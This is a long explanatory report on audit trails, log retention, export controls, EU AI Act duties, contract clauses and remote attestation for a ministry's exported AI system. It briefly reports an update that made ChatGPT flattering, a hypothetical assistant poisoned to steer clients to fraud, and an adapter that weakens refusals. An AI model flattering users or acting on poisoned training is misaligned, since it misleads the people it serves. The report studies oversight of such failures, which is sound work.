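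If the contractor's job record is missing or the ministry doubts it, the adapter may still contain some evidence. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes hiding invisible markers in documents before anyone trains on them. An auditor can later query the model to check whether it learned the markers, without access to its weights. The paper reports high detection rates and few false alarms. But the ministry must have marked its letters in advance, and a positive result shows that someone trained on them but doesn't identify who.

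A stricter proposal, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), would have the contractor prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that the job used the declared data and followed an agreed policy. According to the paper, verifying the training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Proof that the contractor trained on the declared 42,000 letters, for example, wouldn't show that those letters were suitable.

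### A trail written for auditors

Few organisations could assemble these tables quickly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that the necessary information is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. It proposes a single audit trail that covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to incident handling.

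Small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the tools that developers already use. When a fine-tuning job starts, a test finishes or a deployment changes, the emitter writes an event in a common format. Each event has a time, an actor, a type and, where they apply, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An append-only store links the events with hashes, and an auditor can filter the events by identifier to get one timeline.

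Unlike ordinary development tools, the design has people record their decisions in the same trail as other events. These decisions include approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and formal statements, such as one about a dataset's licence. Each event lists the person responsible, the reasons, the versions it covers and any conditions. A regulator or an industry could add rules to the common format, for example that no deployment may be complete without an earlier approval. With that rule, the ministry's trail would have exposed the use of a housing model for benefits letters, if somebody had recorded the extension as a deployment.

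For supply chains, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed pointers instead of raw logs. The contractor would give the ministry the location and number of the event for job 38, the hash of the adapter and a short summary. The ministry could then check that its own records refer to the same job without seeing the contractor's training methods. In a dispute, the ministry would still depend on the contractor to open the full record.

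They built only part of this, a small Python library that records training runs, datasets, requests to a running model and human decisions, and can check the hash chain. They illustrate the design with two invented examples, a bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage and a medical assistant. They leave studies with real developers and auditors to future work. Their evidence that the trail is easy to adopt is that attaching it to common tools takes only a few lines of code. As they describe it, users of the tool for recording approvals type in the name of the person responsible, so an organisation would need signatures to stop someone from entering a colleague's name.

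They also write that replaying the hash chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but a chain alone does not reveal the loss of its newest records. In a test by Tallam, a plain chain missed 11.8% of 2,000 random deletions. The missed deletions were all at the end of the log, and regular attestations of the latest hash exposed every one.

Tallam objects to labelling existing logs as audit records, as many organisations would rather do, because developers write logs to find faults. An entry such as "adapter loaded, 2.1 s" helps a programmer find out why the server was slow, but it doesn't show which adapter the server loaded or under whose authority. Tallam wants evidence to have fixed fields, cover every decision, reveal alterations and make sense even if neighbouring records are missing. The record of an AI agent's action would include the chain of delegation, the rule that allowed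 the action and whether each security system carried out its part.

Tallam calls such evidence "complete by construction" because the software that makes each decision also writes the record. The record is complete only for actions that pass through that software. Tallam also does not specify how several organisations would maintain a joint trail, which an exported system needs from the first day.

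### Causes, effects and motives

Even a complete trail gives a sequence of events but "not causal explanation", as Ojewale and colleagues put it. The contractor's adapter arrived on Friday and the bad letter on Monday, but the clerk may have phrased the request in a way that would have led the old version to write a bad letter too.

Replaying Monday's requests on both versions would help settle this. Because answers vary at random, the ministry would have to send each request to each version many times, with the same settings and retrieved documents.

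Changes can also interact. Suppose Lindqvist had never restored the prompt, and the ministry replayed 200 requests that the model should refuse. The old system refuses 190 of them. The system refuses 186 with the new prompt alone and 170 with the adapter alone, but only 60 with both. Anyone who tested the changes separately would have considered both minor.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Even a flawless log of the update would therefore have listed a series of apparent improvements.

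Motives are even harder to establish. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident, because developers choose many training settings by trial and error. If job 38 weakened the refusals, the training record would probably look much the same whether the contractor was careless or malicious. Messages among the contractor's staff would be better evidence of intent.

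What an investigator can establish also depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has the weights and fine-tuning data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has logs and retrieved documents, can rule out some other causes and reaches medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can't tell whether the model or its input was corrupted. The confidence ratings are invented too, and nobody has tried the method on a collection of real investigations, but the pattern is plausible.

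The ministry is better placed than that firm because it can demand the adapter and the dataset from its own contractor, but it cannot demand the equivalent from the base model's supplier. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications, describes the life cycle of language models' training data as still opaque. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), based on work with a bank, found that companies building on another firm's model may struggle to get the technical information they need to show that they comply with the law. The ministry's trace will therefore usually end at the hash of the supplier's weights.

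### Copies outside the record

If someone copies the weights to a machine elsewhere, the ministry's records end with the copying, if anyone recorded it. Only whoever runs the copy will have records of its later training, changes and use. Staeves and colleagues point out that a hosting company's usage and billing records may be the only evidence left when investigators can't reach a model. Those records won't exist if the thief runs the copy on their own hardware.

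A supplier that finds a suspicious model can try to establish where it came from. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang et al., 2025) surveys two broad approaches: planting a mark in advance, or inferring the origin afterwards from the model's statistical and internal properties. For example, a developer can train a model to memorise an artificial, abnormal piece of data and later check whether a suspect model has memorised it too. But Staeves and colleagues list whether a model is stolen among the questions that still require new analysis techniques.

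A supplier that marks each customer's copy differently might learn whose copy leaked, but not whether a ministry administrator, the contractor or an outside intruder took it. It also can't test a stolen copy for its mark if the thief keeps the model private.

### Use logs and confidentiality

The use record for draft 90412 would be most useful if it contained the clerk's full request and the model's full answer, but it would then also contain the neighbour's benefit payments. A log like this for a whole government would hold citizens' medical histories, policy drafts and companies' trade secrets, and the ministry would particularly want to keep it from the supplier.

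Withholding this material slows investigations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025. The company could not easily distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened the investigation that uncovered three infrastructure bugs only in late August. Anthropic says its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). The controls protected users but kept engineers from some of the examples they needed. A supplier investigating a foreign ministry's system can expect more difficulty than a company investigating its own service.

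The ministry can reduce the exposure in several ways, each of which costs an investigator something.

| Measure | How it works | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software replaces names and case numbers with codes | Can't tell whether the model disclosed a real payment or invented one |
| Hashes only | The log keeps a fingerprint of each request and answer | Can confirm an exact copy of a letter, but can't read the original |
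| Sealed storage | The ministry encrypts the text, and two officials must agree to open it | Waits for permission and can't browse for unknown patterns |
| Aggregate reports | The ministry shares only counts and summaries | Misses rare events and can't follow up a single letter |
| Short retention | The ministry deletes the text after a fixed period | Loses the early evidence of slow or late-discovered problems |

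Redaction works better if the same person always gets the same code, because an investigator can then notice that one clerk asked about one citizen 30 times. But software will miss indirect descriptions such as "the baker opposite the church", so even a redacted log needs protection. A log of hashes is safer, but an investigator can't use it to identify a letter that the clerk edited before posting.

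Sealed storage preserves the most evidence. It suits a case that starts with a known letter, since the officials can open only that record. It works less well when the supplier suspects a general fault and doesn't know which letters to ask for. A compromise is to run an agreed search program inside the ministry and open only the records it selects, although the program will find only what its designers thought to look for.

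Aggregate reports can hide serious problems. If the model drafts 50,000 letters a week and 40 of them disclose private information, the refusal rate might move by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The party that writes the report also chooses what to leave out. Anthropic reviewed summaries of how people use Claude before sharing them with outside partners. It shared most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how users got around its safeguards, and briefly gave the reason for each removal. Publishing those methods would be risky, but someone investigating a safeguard failure would want to see them. Because the reasons were given, readers at least know that something is missing.

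The six weeks of complaints about Claude Code are a useful guide to how long the ministry should keep text. If it deleted text after 30 days and began investigating only after six weeks of complaints, it would already have lost the first 12 days, along with the last normal answers before the fault. The EU's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems may also rule out a very short retention period.

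The ministry can keep some records longer than others. Development and administration records are comparatively few and, apart from the training letters, contain little about citizens, so it can keep them for years. It could delete the text of drafts after 90 days but keep each draft's time, configuration hash and filter score. At 500 bytes a draft and 10,000 drafts a day, these details would take up less than two gigabytes a year. If the ministry learned a year later that job 38 had been faulty, it could still count the letters the adapter had drafted. To warn the people concerned, it would also need to have kept the case numbers, which are personal data too.

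## What export rules, AI law and contracts require

The ministry only partly decides how long it keeps its records and who may see them. Export rules come from the country that supplies the technology and mostly concern chips and the companies that use them. AI law usually comes from the country where people use the system. A contract can cover what both leave out, but it binds only the organisations that sign it.

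### Approved data centres abroad

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on advanced chips, issued the rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). It allowed operators of foreign data centres to apply in advance for approval as a "validated end-user" (VEU). An approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

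The approval covered particular sites. The regulation as it stood that November, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, let an operator move chips within a country only to another of its own approved locations. The operator also had to sign a statement, on terms BIS set out in a supplement, promising to use the chips only for authorised purposes, follow the scheme's record-keeping rules and let US officials inspect the site. The general export regulations require companies to keep their export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks.

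In January 2025, BIS added security guidelines. Together, the scheme and guidelines called for a logging and monitoring plan, logs of how customers used the computers, and a yearly attestation by an outside party. They also included a test of whether extracting a model's weights would take at least six months, the period used in the earlier calculation of a limit on outgoing data.

The largest companies could obtain one approval for many countries, on stricter terms. They had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. Those based in close US allies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group of countries. To show that it had stayed within this limit, a company would have needed an accurate inventory of every chip that it, its parent and its subsidiaries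 owned.

These terms came closer to requiring administrator logs than any other US export rule described here, but a log of use mainly records which customer rented which machines. The logging plan could also have covered administrators, but the operator would have written it. An auditor checking that staff followed the plan may never ask whether it left out reads of the weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

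The guidelines were one part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. The rule sorted countries into tiers, limited how much computing power most of them could import, and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, but a press release can't repeal a regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditor to decide whether the press release counted as a rule. More than a year after the announcement, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule but had not formally rescinded it. In August 2026, a data-centre operator reading the regulations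 would still have found detailed security guidelines that BIS did not intend to apply.

BIS completed its rescission of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing.

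It is less clear how much of the VEU scheme remains. BIS describes the rescission as undoing the Diffusion Rule's changes. That would remove the January 2025 guidelines but keep the October 2024 scheme, which predates the rule, along with its record-keeping and on-site reviews. However, in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) reports in one place that BIS removed the data-centre framework from the regulations and in another that it removed only the caps. It seems more likely that the October 2024 scheme survives, but an operator that holds an approval should check the current section 748.15 before relying on that approval.

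The end of the weights control, the only US export control written specifically for model weights, matters more for a case like the ministry's. If an administrator copies the supplier's weights to a server in a third country, the supplier can no longer argue that the copying needed a licence under that control. Broader rules, such as those against helping foreign weapons programmes, may still apply to whoever receives the copy. But for an ordinary unauthorised copy, the supplier must now rely mainly on its contract and trade secret law.

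### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The same rule introduced a control on remote access. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts.

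Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", under the executive order that also changed NIST's vocabulary, so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

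"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The table applies the same formula to newer Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
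|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 330 |

The threshold is a small fraction of a large data centre's computing power. Microsoft's existing and licensed chips for the United Arab Emirates, for example, are equivalent to 81,900 A100s, or about 34 times the threshold. The threshold doesn't affect the ministry, because its server with eight H200s has about 1% of the necessary TPP and the ministry doesn't rent it to anyone.

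A customer just below the limit could still train a powerful model. Chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At an average of 40% of that speed, they would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is close to 10²⁵, the amount of training computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The rule would therefore slow a Chinese developer that rents from one data centre, but it would not prevent serious work. It also would not stop a developer from renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators.

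BIS anticipated a simpler evasion, in which one operator splits the chips between sites. The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supply 400 H200s to the same Chinese company therefore exceed the threshold together, even though each is well below it alone.

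The licence requirement can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data centre begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H200s from a data centre, and a Chinese company buys the start-up the following year. The data centre would now seem to need a licence, even though the chips have not moved and the contract has not changed. Operators that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

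### Proving who the tenants are

BIS demands "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Under US export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. Officials may infer this awareness if the company deliberately avoids finding out, so an operator can't protect itself by not questioning its tenants.

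BIS had already set related conditions in January 2026 for chips sold to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). Under that rule, the buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory had to review every shipment before it left the United States. This review happens once, before the chips are installed, so it can't show who uses them afterwards.

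To prove compliance with the November rule, an operator would need records along these lines.

| Question | Useful record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does the site have? | Inventory of chips by serial number and location | Omits chips that somebody installed without entering them |
| How many chips did each tenant have, and when? | History of every assignment of machines to tenants | An administrator may be able to assign machines outside the billing system |
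| Who owns the tenant? | Company registry extracts and signed declarations, with the date of each check | Nominee shareholders; later changes of ownership |
| Who uses the chips that a reseller rents? | The reseller's customer list | The reseller may refuse to disclose it |
| Do several sites count as one? | Network plans and records of jobs that ran across sites | Engineers can connect the sites later |
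| Does an exemption apply? | Evidence of what the tenant runs | Requires the operator to look into the tenant's work |

The last row concerns commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social networks or products in online shops. BIS exempted them from the licence requirement because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a large Chinese internet company may want to do both. An operator that respects its tenants' privacy would have to judge how they use the chips from what they tell it, or from indirect signs such as traffic between the machines.

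BIS's summary of the due diligence duty concerns customers and their owners and doesn't mention a log of administrators' actions. But the assignment history in the second row is only as reliable as the operator's control of its administrators. An administrator could lend a tenant 300 extra H200s overnight with a single command, without changing the tenant's invoice. A log of such commands, stored where that administrator can't edit it, would be better evidence than the invoices. The general five-year rule was written for export transactions, and it's unclear whether it also covers a tenant's daily use of chips that arrived long ago. A cautious operator would keep the assignment history for five years anyway.

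The new rule adds a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter files reports. According to Gayed, monthly reporting starts on 1 December 2026. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Gayed welcomes this as an improvement on the Diffusion Rule's quotas, which Gayed believes drove friendly governments towards non-US suppliers. A Malaysian operator might reasonably see the exemption as a trade preference. It doesn't seem to reflect any difference in record-keeping between the two companies, though BIS can investigate an American parent more easily.

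Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represents the industry, says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had little reason to record where their tenants' parent companies were based, and they now have 90 days to find out.

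### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes AI exports. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models, software and services for sale abroad. The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models and systems. The International Trade Administration's April 2026 call for proposals repeats this requirement and cites NIST standards, but it does not mandate access logs.

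An applicant could presumably satisfy the call with a general promise to follow NIST's catalogue of controls, without specifying which events will be recorded. This is a particular problem for a package with several suppliers. If one company provides the chips, another the model and a third the cloud software, each could follow NIST's controls within its own part while nobody records a change that crosses from one part to another.

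The programme could favour services that an American provider itself runs and monitors, as IFP recommended to the Commerce Department. It might, for example, require exporters to keep administration records for five years and to include a right to audit in every sale.

A log that an American company keeps for the US government looks to foreign buyers like another form of foreign control. The reaction to the Diffusion Rule shows that such objections can matter. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US allies before the government dropped the rule. A record that the importer holds and an agreed third party can check would probably meet less resistance, although it would give the US government less information.

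### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the ministry's case, the supplier would usually be the provider and the ministry the deployer.

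| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
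| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | The same |

National authorities can demand the provider's logs if they give reasons, and deployers must cooperate with them. But the Act gives neither the supplier nor the ministry a general right to inspect the other's logs. The duty to keep logs covers those "under its control", so it falls on whichever party holds them. The supplier holds most of the logs when it runs the service, but the ministry may hold all of them if the supplier hands over the weights. If each holds some of the logs, each must keep its own, but these articles do not require them to use common identifiers or clocks.

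The six-month minimum doesn't necessarily conflict with the ministry's plan to delete the text of drafts after 90 days. Article 12 requires the system to record events, but generally not to store every request and answer. The ministry would have to keep the other details of each draft for at least six months. Data protection law may then require it to delete personal details earlier than an investigator would like.

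Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

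The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, whom authorities can ask for the logs. Buyers outside the EU get much less from the Act. If a French company sold a high-risk system only to a ministry in Africa, and nobody used its output in the EU, the logging articles would probably not apply.

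Not every government chatbot would count as high-risk. A model that polishes the wording of letters after an official has made the decision may be exempt because it performs a narrow or preparatory task. If the ministry uses the same model to assess whether somebody qualifies for benefits, it is probably high-risk. In the earlier example, someone quietly extended the model from housing letters to benefits letters. An extension like this could change the ministry's legal duties even if the software stays the same.

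### Whether the Act covers administrators

Article 12 leaves fairly open which events must be logged. The logs must help identify risks and "substantial modifications", help the provider monitor the system after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

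Some privileged actions fit this description well, such as an administrator switching off the safety filter or the contractor installing an adapter that weakens refusals. A log that missed these changes would do little to help identify a modification, so a regulator could argue that Article 12 covers them. A provider might answer that the article concerns the AI system's own operation, and that an edit to a configuration file belongs in the server's log. The text supports both readings, though the first fits the article's purpose better.

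It is harder to argue that Article 12 covers copying the weights, because copying doesn't change the system and may never affect anyone who uses the original. The same is true of an engineer who reads citizens' letters without changing anything. The Act requires high-risk systems to be secure against attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. Access logs would be natural evidence of that security, but the Act doesn't specifically require them.

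Article 12 lists required log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list includes these users, who check the system's answers, but does not mention the administrator who could change the database.

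The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its security measures apply only to signatories that make the most capable models. The measures include a registry of all the devices and places that hold unreleased model weights, monitoring of access to those devices, and alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. If such a company stores its weights in a partner's data centre abroad, the code gives it a reason to demand access records from that partner. The code doesn't help a ministry that builds its own system from weights anyone can download.

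Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, a project of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers common logging capabilities for AI systems and a shared model for the information in the records. A shared format would make it easier to combine the supplier's, contractor's and ministry's logs, but would not create any legal duty by itself. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the standard is a harmonised European one listed in the EU's Official Journal. A ministry can require ISO/IEC 24970 in a contract without waiting for such a listing.

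### What to put in the contract

Ministries and suppliers therefore have to write most of the rules for administrator logs themselves. They can model an audit clause on two European laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must provide the information needed to show that it complies, and allow inspections by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for banks and insurers. Contracts for technology that supports their critical functions must give them, their auditors and their regulators unrestricted rights of access and inspection, and let them take copies of important documents.

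Both laws give the customer rights over the supplier, but neither lets the supplier inspect the customer. A supplier needs that right when it hands over weights and the customer controls the server. It has to negotiate for it, and the best time is before delivery, while the ministry still wants something from the supplier.

The contract should begin with a schedule of events to record, including at least reads and copies of the weights, and changes to the model, system prompt, filters, keys and log settings. It should also name the organisation that keeps the record of each event. A promise to maintain "appropriate logs" is nearly useless in a dispute, because the parties will disagree about what was appropriate. The schedule must also bind the contractor. If the ministry promises the supplier a record of every fine-tuning job but its contract with the contractor doesn't cover records, the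 ministry has promised something it can't deliver.

The next table gives possible terms for the ministry's case. The periods are illustrative.

| Matter | Possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Administration and development records for five years after the contract ends; text of drafts for 90 days | One side deletes records before the other learns of a fault |
| Proof of integrity | The ministry sends a signed root of its log every minute; a root more than 15 minutes late counts as an incident | The ministry rewrites the log before an inspection |
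| Requests for single records | The holder produces a named record within three working days, or within 24 hours during an incident | Delay makes the record useless |
| Inspection | One scheduled visit a year, and another after any serious incident | The only inspection takes place after weeks of preparation |
| Choice of auditor | Both sides approve a list of three firms at signing; if all three become unavailable, an arbitration body appoints another | One side blocks every candidate |
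| Disputes | Once either side gives notice, both suspend deletion of the relevant records | Routine deletion destroys the evidence |
| End of contract | The ministry deletes the weights and lets the auditor check; both sides keep their logs | The supplier loses all access to evidence when the licence expires |

The supplier should accept matching duties. It knows which of its engineers used the support connection, what instructions they had, and what each software update contained. The ministry's gateway can record that an update arrived, but an auditor would need the supplier's development records to learn why one of the supplier's filters became more lenient. If the supplier won't show its source code to the ministry, it could let the agreed auditor examine the code and report only whether the update matched its description.

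Large cloud companies often resist individual inspections, because thousands of customers might each want one and an inspector could see other customers' data. They usually offer a report from an accounting firm instead. The best-known kind, SOC 2, gives the accountant's opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months. Such a report may be adequate for door locks and staff accounts, but it will rarely show what a particular engineer did on a particular day. The company also helps decide which systems the accountants examine. A customer can accept the report for routine assurance and reserve the right to see specific records after an incident.

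A contract also needs consequences that the parties would use. Few suppliers would switch off a government's system over one missing record, and few ministries would buy a system on those terms. Withholding security patches would be worse, since it would leave citizens' data exposed. It makes more sense to start with a small consequence, such as requiring the holder to explain the gap in writing within five days. A second unexplained gap might allow the supplier to withhold new versions of the model while still delivering patches.

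The most useful consequence may be a rule of evidence. The parties can agree that if one of them fails to produce a record that the schedule required it to keep, an arbitrator may assume the record would have supported the other side. This greatly reduces what a ministry would otherwise gain by losing a log that shows its administrator copied the weights. The arbitrator should still have discretion, so that a supplier does not win a case merely because a disk failed or lightning struck a data centre.

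Even with a well-written clause, the ministry may refuse the auditor entry and accept the penalty, or its country's law may forbid it to disclose the records at all. The contract can require each side to identify such laws before signing, and to allow inspection inside the country if records can't leave it. The supplier might also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the ministry cooperating after every incident, such as signed reports that the hardware regularly generates about the software it has loaded.

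## Checking a distant system by remote attestation

A contract can oblige the ministry to run only approved software, but the supplier can't see from abroad whether it does. Remote attestation gives the supplier evidence that comes from the server's processor rather than from the ministry's administrators. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor, where the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it. The processor uses this key to sign a statement identifying the software the machine has loaded.

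### From a built-in key to a working model

Suppose the supplier ships the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key. Each time the ministry starts the server, the two sides go through six steps:

1. The server loads its software into a protected area of memory. The hardware hashes each part as it loads and combines the hashes: m(i) = H(m(i−1), H(part i)). The final value, called the measurement, depends on every part and on their order.
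2. The supplier sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a reply containing the measurement, the challenge and a new public key. The matching private key exists only inside the protected area.
4. The supplier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, to confirm that the reply came from a genuine chip. It also checks that the reply contains the new challenge. Otherwise the ministry could resend a reply from a day when the server was running approved software.
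5. The supplier compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
6. If the measurement is on the list, the supplier encrypts the weights key with the public key from the reply and sends it. Only software in the protected area can decrypt it.

If a technician now carried a spare disk out of the data centre, it would hold only encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.

An administrator might still try to read the decrypted weights from the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting the memory of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hypervisor and the machine's main operating system never hold the keys, and the hardware detects tampering with the memory. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*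 (2025) explains that designers assume an attacker who controls all the other software on the machine, including its firmware and hypervisor. A ministry administrator has roughly this much control.

Language models run mostly on AI chips, so Nvidia has extended the protected area to include those chips. On its Blackwell chips, the hardware also encrypts the link to the processor and the links between the AI chips. The weights, the clerk's request and the answer stay protected throughout.

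Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the result as a separation between whoever runs the chip, whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. Here the ministry runs the server and the chip makers secure it, but the data are split between the ministry, which owns the letters, and the supplier, which owns the weights. Software in the protected area can read both, so the ministry should check the measurement before it sends in any letters, and the supplier should check it before releasing the key.

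### Attesting to the logging software

The approved software can include a logging program. If a ministry administrator replaces it with one that skips certain events, the measurement changes and the supplier withholds the weights key at the next start. The program can also create its own signing key inside the protected area. An administrator can make an ordinary server sign a false record, but can't use this key without going through the approved program. The program can be set to run the model only if it has recently sent out a root of the log's hash tree.

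Attestation can therefore show that the server loaded the right logging software. It can't show that the log is complete or true.

| Gap | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after start-up | Lindqvist edits the system prompt while the server is running | Software in the protected area accepts only prompts that both sides have signed |
| Events outside the protected area | The ministry runs another model on a second server | Evidence from other equipment, or inspection |
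| Flaws in the approved software | An attacker uses a bug in the serving software to copy the weights | Independent review, and fast removal of faulty versions from the approved list |
| False information from outside | The ministry's host system supplies the wrong time or an old copy of the disk | An outside time source, and counters that can only increase |

The first gap is that the signed measurement normally describes the software as it was at launch. If the supplier sent a new challenge an hour after Lindqvist's edit, it would receive the same measurement as before. Some systems can add later changes to the measurement, but only if the software reports them.

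The third gap, an exploitable bug in the code in the protected area, is harder to close. An attacker can use the bug to take the data while the hardware keeps protecting the code and signing correct statements about it. The supplier must also stop approving old versions, or an administrator could reinstall one with a known bug.

Updates can also cause delays, because every security patch changes the measurement and somebody has to approve the new value before the server restarts. If the ministry installs an urgent patch on a Sunday while the supplier's office is closed, the model won't start until Monday.

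### Public lists of permitted software

Nobody can tell from a measurement what the software does, so if the supplier alone keeps the approved list, the ministry has to trust that each value on it stands for harmless code.

Apple has tried to solve a similar problem with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Under the design in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only public log, where outsiders can detect any later removal. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it, and it would send nothing to a server on which Apple had loaded unlisted software.

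Apple also promised to publish every production release for inspection within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it gave researchers tools to inspect releases, check the log's consistency and run a release on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

The design removes much of the privileged access that other systems only record. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands on a distant machine. They can send out only the types of log entry that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. These limits protect users' requests, but they would leave someone investigating a harmful answer with far less evidence than the ministry's use log provides.

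A public log would also keep the supplier from quietly preparing a special version for the ministry alone, because the measurement would have to appear where researchers and other customers could see it. However, with a delay of up to 90 days, a release could run for weeks before any outsider examined it. Users also depend on Apple for the chips, the certificates and the software, although an outside observer monitors its hardware checks. An exported system usually involves several companies, which makes it harder to build but reduces reliance on any one of them.

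### Physical access to the server

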